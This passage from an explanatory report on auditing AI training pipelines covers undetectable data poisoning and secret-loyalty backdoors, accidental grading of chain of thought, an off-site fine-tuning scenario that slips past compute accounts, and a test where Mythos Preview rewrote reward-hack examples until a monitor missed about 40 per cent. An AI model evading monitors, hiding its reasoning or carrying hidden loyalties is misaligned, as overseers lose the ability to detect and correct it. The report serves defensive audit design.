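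A more careful culprit would copy the 400 conversations into the chat-v7 folder, so that the configuration was accurate and the token counts added up. To catch this, the auditor needs to compare the folder that the run used with a hash or row count recorded when somebody approved chat-v7. If the conversations were already there at approval, the hash and row count will match too. The auditor is then left with evidence of where each example came from, such as a supplier's delivery, a log of the model that generated it, or the account that uploaded it.

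### When every example looks harmless

Once the auditor finds style-v1, the engineer explains that it was meant to shorten replies. The auditor reads all 400 conversations and finds ordinary questions with short, accurate answers. None mentions a company or a politician.

This supports the engineer's account but doesn't show that the data is safe. Banerjee and Aarne say they know of no technique for detecting the data behind inductive backdoors or subliminal learning, where the examples need not show the trait the model learns. They say the same of "phantom transfer", a poisoning method that has evaded defenders who knew exactly what it targeted. They consider it easier to search for the examples behind a known behaviour, but an auditor looking for a secret loyalty usually doesn't know the principal or the trigger.

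The auditor can instead measure the effect of style-v1 by retraining sft-2 without it, which takes another 200 GPU-hours plus the compute to repeat any later stages. If the original model gives shorter replies than the retrained one, that supports the engineer's explanation. But the data could have both shortened replies and instilled a loyalty that appears only after a trigger, and the loyalty would probably not show up in the comparison.

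The company doesn't have to resolve this to protect its users, because it can release the retrained model. That is probably the best answer for a small, dispensable source, but it would not work for all of chat-v7, which the model needs.

### Training errors that developers found late

Published accounts of honest mistakes give some idea of how much companies notice in their own pipelines. Xu and colleagues had to discard their first run of the smaller model's opening training stage, partly because the text mixture had silently lost its maths, code and high-quality English web pages. The data was scattered across engineers' personal folders and no single list covered it, so the launch scripts found only part of it. The loss on text eventually recovered, but the test scores did not. An auditor who looked only at the loss curve might have approved a run that was missing large parts of its declared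 data.

Errors in grading code can persist across several models. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that an error had given scoring code access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Developers try to avoid this because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. The error affected about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes, in three areas of work, and had also affected two earlier models.

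Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that one case of accidental training against the chain of thought (CoT), which affected 8 per cent of episodes, should have been easy to find. Reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have been enough, Redwood argues, if the reader knew what to look for. The chance that 100 random samples would all miss an error this common is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. But an earlier error at Anthropic had affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training, and 100 random checks would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

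Redwood Research also suggests changing only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and checking whether the score changes. An auditor looking for loyalties could adapt this by swapping one company's name for another in an answer. If the score is consistently higher for one company, the grader is biased towards it, whether or not anyone intended that.

Companies can also search stored records for old errors. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI built a system to detect the same kind of grading mistake, scanned its past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. Companies sometimes disclose only a hint of a problem, as when Anthropic mentioned in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the training run had been flagged as unhealthy in its second half, and that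 this might explain some of the model's results on factual questions.

Some of these mistakes reached released models even though nobody was trying to hide them. A deliberate change of the same size would be harder to find, because the person responsible could choose where to put it and have an explanation ready. These are also only the errors that companies found and disclosed, so they can't be used to estimate how many remain.

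### What AI reviewers can find

AI systems now write much of the code that an auditor would need to review. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). People could not read all of it closely, so AI will have to do part of the review.

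*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports the most direct test of AI reviewers on training jobs. It focuses on customers who misuse a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times. Basic content moderation caught none of the attack datasets.

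The detection rate depended on which tools the agent had and how many false alarms the researchers allowed:

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
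| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, with another agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The agent did best when it could form a suspicion from the data and test it on the model. For example, it worked out a cipher from the training examples, asked a dangerous question in that cipher and decoded the answer. It detected a dataset with 1 per cent harmful examples once it had a tool that summarised every part of the data. In the sft-2 case, the share in style-v1 is only 0.2 per cent. The agent had its lowest detection rate on subliminal learning, where the training data consisted of number sequences.

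These rates would produce many false leads in a large company. Suppose it runs 1,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and one is malicious. At 56.2 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, the agent would flag about ten harmless jobs and have a slightly better than even chance of flagging the malicious one. Investigators would still have only about 11 jobs to check instead of 1,000. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from repeated audits of only five harmless datasets. When the agent had all its tools, lowering the permitted false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to zero cut detection from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent.

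Egler and colleagues were also looking for models that comply with harmful requests. A secretly loyal model might refuse all such requests and still favour its principal, so the detection rate for loyalties could be much lower. Newer models may audit better than Sonnet 4 did, but attackers can use them too.

AI can also compare a written description with the code, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did for research papers in *Dude*. They note that AI reviewers tend to take each claim in the paper and look for the matching code, so they miss anything that appears only in the code. An undeclared data source is one such omission. A single agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 58.7 per cent of known discrepancies, and 91.5 per cent of its reports were correct. Several agents working in both directions, from paper to code and from code to paper, found 75 per cent, but only 74.2 per cent of their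 reports were correct. Some of the false reports treated routine code, such as setup steps, as something the paper should have mentioned. Liu and colleagues improved on this by filtering out trivial findings and having the agents clarify vague descriptions with each other.

Deliberate changes are harder to spot. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a test on nine machine-learning projects, each with an honest version and at least one sabotaged version. The best AI auditor gave a sabotaged version a higher suspicion score than an honest one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for people working with AI help and 50 per cent for guessing. The AI's first suggestion located the flaw in 42 per cent of sabotaged projects, compared with 38 per cent for the people. Both often suspected honest code that merely looked odd. Giving an AI reviewer longer instructions may not help,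 since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code even more.

AI can also review training while it runs. Anthropic's monitor for reinforcement learning caught about 90 per cent of the reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the company tested. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. A single rewrite never brought an example below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model succeeded on about 40 per cent of the examples. Anthropic considers this an unrealistically hard test of the monitor, because the company doesn't train models against it. But an insider who can query the monitor could rewrite data in much the same way before adding it to a run.

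If the same model writes the pipeline and reviews it, it may miss its own mistakes, and a loyalty already in that model could affect both jobs, much as Thompson's compiler passed its alterations to later versions. An auditor should therefore use at least one reviewing model from another developer. The auditor can also test each reviewer by adding undeclared sources like style-v1 to copies of the company's own configurations and measuring how many it finds.

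## The audit boundary: which chips, cloud accounts and copies of the weights are covered

The audit boundary determines which chips, accounts, staff and copies of the weights the audit covers. Auditors can review code, logs and checkpoints only for training they know about. If an engineer tunes the model on an undisclosed cluster, the auditor has no configuration to read and no scheduler entry to match. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, similarly separates checking the compute that auditors can see from checking that they can see all of it.

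### Ownership, control and custody

An ownership rule covers the chips and accounts that the developer legally owns. A control rule covers everything the developer can direct, whoever owns it. A custody rule covers every place that holds or has held a copy of the model's weights or of the earlier checkpoints it descends from.

| Where training might happen | Ownership | Control | Custody of the weights |
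|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster the company owns | In | In | In if a copy has been there |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Out | In | In if a copy has been there |
| Partner's data centre | Out | In for the chips that the company directs | In if a copy has been there, whoever directs the chips |
| Contractor's machines | Out | In if the company directs the work | In if the contractor received a copy |
| Subsidiary | In if wholly owned, otherwise unclear | In if the parent can direct it | In if it received a copy |
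| Employee's personal cloud account | Out | Unclear | In if a copy has been there |
| Outside fine-tuning service | Out | In for the company's own jobs | In, because the service needs a copy to train |

An audit boundary based on ownership is easy to check against a register of assets, but a company can move work outside it by changing a contract. Accountants had the same problem with debt. The US energy company Enron, for example, kept debts off its books by placing them in partnerships that it treated as independent. Under current accounting rules, whether a company must include an entity in its accounts depends mainly on whether it controls that entity.

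Control is a better test, but it can depend on facts that an auditor cannot see. A company does not control an engineer's private cloud account. But if the chief executive asks the engineer to run a training job on it, the company is directing the work, even though the account looks the same from outside.

Defining the boundary by who holds the weights means the auditor doesn't have to establish who gave the order. A private account is covered as soon as a copy of the weights arrives there, although the auditor still has to discover that it arrived.

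### Why follow the weights

Fine-tuning changes existing weights, so it requires a copy of the model or of one of its ancestors. A secret training stage can affect users only if its result also gets back into the chain of checkpoints that leads to the deployed model.

Chips are much harder to track than copies of the weights. Anybody with a payment card can rent chips, and no list could include every one that an engineer might use for a weekend. A company that keeps its weights private should have copies in a limited number of places, and every new copy has to come from an existing one. The auditor can therefore start from the places known to hold the weights and trace the copies made from them.

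This saves less effort inside the company than one might hope, because a large developer probably loads its models onto most of its clusters, either for research or for customers. If 50,000 chips serve a model in groups of 16, there are 3,125 copies in memory, and the number changes with demand. It makes more sense to list sites (clusters and storage accounts) and the people who can read from each than to list every copy. Custody helps most outside the company's own systems, where nobody could list all the chips.

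One objection is that a stolen copy of the weights will be missing from the company's list. But a stolen copy can change the deployed model only if somebody tunes it and puts it back, and hashes or the record of declared runs can expose that step. The company therefore also needs to record every set of weights that enters its systems from elsewhere.

Adapters complicate both lists. An adapter trained on an old checkpoint may still work on a newer one if the two are similar, so retired checkpoints have to stay on the list for as long as anyone keeps them. An adapter is also small enough to bring back unnoticed. One with 0.1 per cent as many weights as the largest K2 model would take up about 0.76 gigabytes.

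Custody is weakest for open-weight models. The K2 Team has published its checkpoints, so anyone may have copies and a list of them would be useless. If a company privately fine-tunes someone else's open model, custody can cover the checkpoints it makes from then on. However, an outsider could still train an adapter on the public version and get someone inside the company to merge it into the private one.

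If the auditor tracks only who held the model's own weights, they will also miss influence through training data and grading. The list should therefore include teacher models and the models that grade answers, and the auditor needs a separate list of data suppliers.

The most practical boundary requires the developer to account for chip time on all the hardware it controls and to list every other site that has received the weights. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, treat external compute as a loophole in compute disclosures and recommend that companies explicitly state they are not using it. Such a statement proves little, but if external compute were discovered later, the company would find it harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding about scope.

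### Anthropic's suppliers and spending

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Anthropic's *S-1*, as US companies call this kind of filing, is a good test of the three rules because most of the chips the company uses belong to somebody else. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main cloud suppliers. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives these commitments from a draft of the filing:

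| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google-designed chips called TPUs) | More than $160 billion |
| Google Cloud | $111 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion |
| Microsoft | $31 billion |

Even the total depends on what is counted. Forlini puts future commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while the headline of Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives $800 billion. The difference may come from how each counts leases and deals still under negotiation.

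Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute. An audit limited to chips that Anthropic owns would exclude the leased ones. But Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that accountants treat these leases more like investments in equipment, and cloud services as an ordinary expense. An auditor who used the balance sheet to decide what Anthropic owns would therefore include the leased chips and leave out the cloud chips, even though the same engineers could be sending the same kinds of job to both.

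A control boundary would include both. According to Forlini, Anthropic has built its own software to decide which workloads run on which suppliers' chips. A list of the machines this software can send work to would be a sensible first draft of the boundary, though the auditor would need the suppliers' records to find machines the software does not manage.

Cloud companies might also have custody of a model's weights. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer the Claude models to their own customers. If one of these companies runs Claude on machines that its own staff manage, it has custody of a copy of the weights.

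Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reports that most of this went to research and development, and less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. An auditor can use customers' bills as some check on the compute that serves them, but has no such check on research and development because nobody outside the company pays for experiments.

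Anthropic's spending on compute has also grown, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Strauss and O'Reilly report that about $5 billion of the third-quarter figure was short-term compute. If any of those deals brought in new clusters, a list of sites from June would have been out of date by September. The audit boundary therefore needs a date, and the company needs to tell the auditor about each new supplier when it signs the contract.

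The filing is not detailed enough for a process audit. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of the three big cloud companies or how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. It had not filed its contracts with those companies either. Investors may manage without this information, but an auditor testing whether the list of clusters is complete would have to ask for all of it.

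### Evidence from outside the company

To test whether the developer's list is complete, the auditor can look for missing sites and accounts in four kinds of outside record.

| Record | What could expose a missing site or account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | A manufacturer delivered more chips than the company lists | Cloud chips go to the provider, whoever later uses them |
| Cloud invoices | A provider confirms an account that the company did not list | The auditor has to know which providers to ask |
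| Audited accounts | The company paid a supplier that is missing from the list | Small payments rarely get individual attention |
| Power use | A site draws more electricity than its listed chips need | Small jobs disappear in normal variation |

Chip sales records are useful for finding whole clusters that a company hasn't listed. If a manufacturer delivered 52,000 chips to a company that lists 50,000, the 2,000 unlisted chips could supply 48,000 GPU-hours a day. They may be spares in a warehouse, which the auditor can visit.

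Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a June 2026 attempt to reconstruct the company's prospectus from public sources, notes that a reported compute contract worth $1.25 billion a month surfaced in the filing of the supplier, SpaceX, rather than in Anthropic's. An auditor can look for such contracts by asking cloud providers, including those the audited company says it does not use, to search their records for its name, billing addresses, email domains and payment cards.

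Some suppliers have a financial interest in the developer. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all made significant investments in Anthropic. A supplier's confirmation is still better evidence than the developer's own ledger, because a false invoice would put the supplier at legal risk too, but the auditor should also check the payments against bank records.

Published accounts are too coarse to reveal fine-tuning. Financial auditors focus on errors large enough to matter to investors, and for a company without steady profits they often set that threshold at 0.5 to 1 per cent of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the lower threshold would be $23 million. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 7.7 million GPU-hours, or roughly four or five pretraining runs of the largest K2 model. The 2026 results are also still unaudited. A process auditor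 should therefore ask for the ledger of individual payments, which lists even small suppliers separately.

Power records have a similar limit. They can help find a building that the company left off its list, but they will not reveal a small job inside a listed building. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and land to hide from grid monitoring and satellites. But the four servers in the Saturday job of 304 GPU-hours would draw only about 40 kilowatts, or 0.04 per cent of the load at a 100-megawatt site.

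### Work split between accounts and providers

A developer could split a training run across several cloud providers so that none of them sees all of it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. The developer might run the parts one after another under different accounts, run them in parallel, or disguise them as another kind of work.

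Seferis and Fist's detection method works only if several assumptions hold. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers know who their customers are and can record each job's chips, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data. They also assume that providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body, and that the developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Information sharing is the weakest assumption, since it happens only partially today and Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political.

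The method first compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potentially training. The method then adds up each customer's suspect jobs over every possible time interval, including parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the operations in each job and t is their combined duration, the customer needs inspection when either condition holds:

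C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ ≥ C

(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)/t ≥ R

C is the regulator's limit on total operations, and R is a rate low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years.

Seferis and Fist conclude that this would catch all but one of the forms of splitting they consider. They argue that dividing a run into consecutive pieces does not change the total, and that disguising a job can only add activity to what training already needs, but they did not test the method on real cloud workloads. The exception is parallel training in which the parts exchange almost no data, such as experts trained separately and combined later. They considered this unproven for frontier models, but the K2 Team trained five specialists separately and merged them, so it is already an ordinary way to run the later stages of training.

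The thresholds are also far too high for fine-tuning. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations for a single job when the limit for a whole run is 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that has since lapsed. Even at full speed, the Saturday job would have performed only about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations. Fast connections between its machines might get it labelled as potentially training, but it would be too small to trigger an inspection. If a regulator lowered the threshold enough to catch it, inspectors would have to examine vast numbers of innocent jobs. For a process audit, the most useful part of the proposal is the identity check, which could link accounts that one company or person holds with different providers.

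Rahman's paper, published in May 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models AI training on unregistered hardware. It finds that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit by spreading the work over many small sites, at a higher cost. This finding weakens the case for relying on data exchange to expose split workloads, and Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as having very little effect.

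Rahman has more confidence in chip registries, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and financial investigation. Large-scale hidden training requires millions or even billions of dollars of hardware, so investigators have purchases to trace. More sites also require more staff, any of whom might report the project. A registry would record who holds each chip and when it changes hands. Some proposals would also have chips prove their location by answering signals from known servers quickly enough to show they are nearby, but most existing chips cannot do this.

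These measures are much less effective against a small fine-tuning job. Someone who rents 16 chips for a day buys no hardware and may not need any help. The chip registry would correctly show the chips in the cloud provider's possession.

### A checkpoint that leaves and comes back

In a hypothetical case, a company with a private model the size of K2's largest finishes a declared fine-tuning run at 18:00 on a Friday. Before anyone registers the final checkpoint, an engineer copies it to a personal account at a small cloud provider. The engineer rents two eight-GPU servers for 20 hours, or 320 GPU-hours, for about $960 at $3 per GPU-hour. After training an adapter and merging it into the model, the engineer copies the full model back, replaces the original with it and registers its hash on Sunday at 09:00 as the output of Friday's run.

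The company's compute accounts balance perfectly, because none of its chips did the extra work. The next run starts from the registered file, so the hashes match as well. The remaining evidence is spread across both sides of the boundary:

| Event | Records inside the company | Records at the cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| The copy leaves | Storage log of an account reading the whole checkpoint | Log of a large upload |
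| The engineer rents servers | None, unless the engineer claims the expense | Name, payment card, invoice and hours |
| The extra training runs | None | Chip use and network traffic, but probably not the code or data |
| The tuned model returns | Storage log of a new file replacing the old one | Log of a large download |
| The file enters the lineage | Registry entry 39 hours after the run ended | None |

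The provider's records are the most direct evidence of the rental, but the auditor has no reason to ask this provider for them until evidence inside the company points to it. The best lead is the storage log, which the auditor can search for accounts that read an entire checkpoint. Excluding the known training and serving systems may leave a list short enough to investigate. The destination address could identify the provider. The company can then ask the engineer to authorise the release of the account's records, or seek a court order if the engineer refuses.

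Without storage logs, the auditor can start from the checkpoint's return. If the company normally registers checkpoints within minutes, a 39-hour delay needs an explanation. The auditor could also re-run the last segment of Friday's training and compare the result with the registered checkpoint. This could expose the adapter if the tolerance for differences is tight enough.

The engineer could have avoided the long delay by letting the company register the honest checkpoint on Friday and bringing back only the adapter. But the adapter would then have to enter the model through a later step, such as a merge, and the auditor could repeat that step from the declared inputs.

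The company's leaders could arrange the same thing and leave records that look legitimate. An executive could send the checkpoint to a partner under a contract for "evaluation", and the partner could return an adapter that supposedly improves formatting. The storage log would show an approved transfer, the ledger would show a genuine invoice, and the merge would appear in the lineage. An ownership boundary would leave out the partner's training, and the executive could argue that a control boundary does too, since the partner chose how to do the work. Under a custody boundary, the partner has to declare the run because it received the weights, and the auditor can ask for the data, code and starting checkpoint before accepting the adapter as part of the model's history.

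## Compute accounts and how large their errors are

A compute account starts with all the chip time a company had available and subtracts every known use. If chip time is left over, a job may be missing from the records. The auditor can find this gap without a log of the missing job, but only if the job is larger than the ordinary errors in the account.

### The balance

For any period, the account should satisfy this equation:

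chips × hours = declared training + experiments + inference + idle time + unexplained compute

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, whether from customers or staff. Suppose a company has 50,000 identical chips. In a 30-day month it has 36 million GPU-hours available (50,000 × 720), and its account might look like this:

| Term | GPU-hours | Likely error (one standard deviation) |
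|---|---|---|
| Available | 36.0 million | 50,000 |
| Declared training | 12.0 million | 60,000 |
| Experiments | 9.5 million | 100,000 |
| Inference | 10.9 million | 200,000 |
| Idle time | 3.1 million | 300,000 |
| Unexplained | 0.5 million | |

The figures are invented. A standard deviation measures typical error, and about two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

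The company has to measure idle time separately. If its accountants record as idle whatever compute the other entries don't cover, unexplained compute will always be zero, even if the other entries are wrong.

### Where the errors come from

The number of available hours depends on when each chip entered service. If the asset register lists 200 new chips as entering service ten days too early, the account overstates the available hours by 48,000 GPU-hours.

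Time lost to interruptions is harder to count. Meta's Llama 3 training run used about 16,000 chips and was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. If every interruption idled all the chips for ten minutes, a month of interruptions would use about 620,000 GPU-hours. The scheduler's log may record this time as training because the job still held its chips, while the repair team's log records some of it as downtime. If a tenth of those hours appear in both logs, the unexplained remainder will be about 62,000 GPU-hours too small. Double counting can therefore offset the hours used by a hidden job, so an auditor should investigate a negative remainder as well as a large positive one.

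Idle time usually has the largest error. Dean and Larsen include in this category spare machines kept ready to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks that have not started work. Companies have less reason to record these hours carefully, because no customer pays for them and no researcher is waiting for a result. It is also unclear whether a server with a model loaded but no requests to answer should count as inference or idle time. The company can choose either, but must not count the same hours as both.

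Shared machines cause a different problem, which is that compute can be credited to the wrong use. Suppose an eight-chip server runs for a day, using 192 GPU-hours, and processes 900 million tokens for customers and 100 million for staff. Dividing the GPU-hours in proportion to tokens gives staff 19. But if staff mostly ask for long answers that take three times as much work per token, their share is 48. The total is 192 either way, so the error doesn't affect the unexplained remainder.

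The same is true of conversion between chip types, if the auditor is careful. Companies often state the size of a mixed fleet in "H100-equivalents", after a common Nvidia chip. The newer H200 performs the same number of operations per second as the H100 but moves data to and from memory about 43 per cent faster. It counts as 1.0 H100 for work limited by arithmetic and up to about 1.43 for work limited by memory, which includes much of inference. For 10,000 H200s, the choice of conversion rate changes the total by as much as 4,300 H100-equivalents. An auditor looking for missing hours can avoid the problem by keeping a separate balance for each chip type.

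### From GPU-hours to FLOP

To convert GPU-hours into FLOP, an auditor needs the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a job sustains:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

On H200s at 40 per cent utilisation, the Saturday job of 304 GPU-hours would come to about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

GPU-hours are better for the main balance because the auditor can count them without knowing what each job computed. But the auditor cannot use them to detect extra work inside a declared job, because every hour booked to that job counts as explained. Estimating the job's FLOP can help. Pretraining the largest K2 model took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per active weight per token. Suppose its developer had booked 2.5 million GPU-hours for the run, which would imply a utilisation of 24 per cent. If similar runs on the same cluster reached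 40 per cent, the declared training should have needed only 1.5 million GPU-hours, and the developer would have to explain the other million.

A run can use more GPU-hours than expected for many honest reasons, such as slow storage, repeated steps after a crash or a badly tuned program. The rule of six also leaves out some real work, including part of the cost of handling long texts. If the auditor can predict utilisation only to within 2 percentage points, the expected 1.5 million GPU-hours is uncertain by about 75,000. This check is therefore good for finding large padding in a declared run, but of little use for finding smaller additions.

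### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published the most detailed proposal so far for such accounts. They want to slow AI development by having companies limit the share of compute they spend on making models more capable. Verified accounts would let competitors and the public check that companies had done so. Lifland, who made the broader case for these disclosures a week earlier, thinks publishing the accounts is desirable but less essential than having outside auditors check them.

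The company first logs every workload in one database. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, and further details that depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who is responsible | What else the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any workloads and agents the job started |
| Inference for customers | Access key or login | Model, tokens and transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
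| Inference for staff | Access key | The same, plus any research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and transcript; the workloads it monitors |

The log leaves out transcripts when the company has promised not to retain the data.

An auditor could use these fields for simple plausibility checks. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, one customer entry has 41 million tokens and 310 GPU-hours, and a staff entry has 6.2 million tokens and 45 GPU-hours. Both rates are between 130,000 and 140,000 tokens per GPU-hour. If another entry for the same model and chip had half that rate, the auditor could ask what the chips did the rest of the time.

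The log's research entries record the code and data but not the model. A process audit needs the model too, because without it an auditor could not tell from these entries which checkpoint a fine-tuning job started from. The links between agents and jobs are very useful, however, because they show which agent launched a run and what that run then launched.

Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit, classifies each workload and estimates idle time. AI systems and people share the work of classification. Anything that makes models more capable counts as "capabilities" work, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and staff inference that supports any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that the definition has many edge cases. Their illustrative result is:

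| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These shares add up to 100 per cent, with no line for unexplained compute. The accompanying report would instead describe possible mistakes, discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also explain the method, give the conversion ratios between chips and describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. This sampling rule suits the proposal's purpose, since large projects matter most for the pace of development, but it makes small jobs less likely to be included. If "other research" took 4 per cent of the 50,000-chip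 fleet, a 304 GPU-hour job within it would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of being among the 30.

Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. It would at first be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later move to financial filings or another channel with real penalties for false statements. They expect the risk of penalties to make chief executives and boards check their own figures more carefully. A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure.

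Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand the strong pressure to cheat that a limit on capabilities research would create. Their main concerns are compute left out of the account and mislabelled capabilities work, neither of which necessarily requires an outright lie. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure. This is a forecast for a system that does not yet exist, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

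An error of 6 per cent could be acceptable if the goal is to slow development. Dean and Larsen consider limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of compute. If the error were 6 per cent of all compute, the true share might be 21 per cent, still far below the 66 per cent in their example without a limit. But an auditor looking for a hidden job could miss a whole pretraining run, because 6 per cent of the 50,000-chip fleet's compute for a month is about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than the largest K2 model's pretraining took.

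### Published allocation figures

In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, the company measured its compute use from 13 to 20 July and found that about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research. The share was about 12 per cent for the part of this work that was based on AI.

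Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they exclude work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers. It added that the share of compute is a poor measure of overall effort, since safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Dean and Larsen's example happens to give nearly the same ratio, with 4 parts of "other research" in 68 parts of research and development.

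A figure like 6 per cent does little to help an auditor find a missing job, because it is a ratio between two kinds of declared work. If a company left a cluster out of both, the ratio could stay the same. A single week is also a small sample, and a large pretraining run that began on 21 July could have changed the share considerably. According to IT之家, Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations use its internal data to check the figures.

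Anthropic nonetheless calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) expresses similar optimism that the amount and allocation of compute can be verified now or soon, partly because inspectors can measure computing resources, for example by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. This is a good argument for checking how a company divides its fleet, but it does not show that the measurements are precise enough to find one small job.

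Accounts in money are even less precise. Downing reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. If all of it had gone to chip time, it would have bought about 3 billion GPU-hours at $3 per GPU-hour, or about 4.5 billion at $2. The difference is roughly a thousand times the compute for pretraining the largest K2 model.

Outside estimates can roughly check the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the computing power that five leading developers use, including what they rent. If a developer declared half as much as Epoch AI estimated, an auditor would have good reason to look for missing clusters, but a gap of a few per cent would mean very little.

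### Accounting standards and legal tolerances

Regulators mostly want to know how much compute went into one model, because some laws apply only above a certain amount. Accounting for this means following the model's history across months and sometimes across companies, whereas a fleet balance covers everything the chips did in a month.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) set out principles for compute accounts in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They argue that without a standard method, it is unclear which activities companies should count and how to report them. The only earlier public guidelines they knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers.

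Their first principle is to count all the compute a project used on the way to the final system. For the merged K2 model, this would include training the five specialists and the run after the merge. It would also include the six hours spent secretly tuning a teacher model in the earlier example, if the teacher belonged to the same project. A company that counted only its final training run could leave out all of these.

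Near-identical models, which Casper and colleagues also discuss, complicate the count. If a company fine-tunes one base model into ten products, each product's history includes the same pretraining run, so an auditor who adds up the ten accounts will count that run ten times. The total could then exceed what the company's chips could have done. To compare model accounts with a fleet balance, the auditor has to list each run once and record which models it contributed to.

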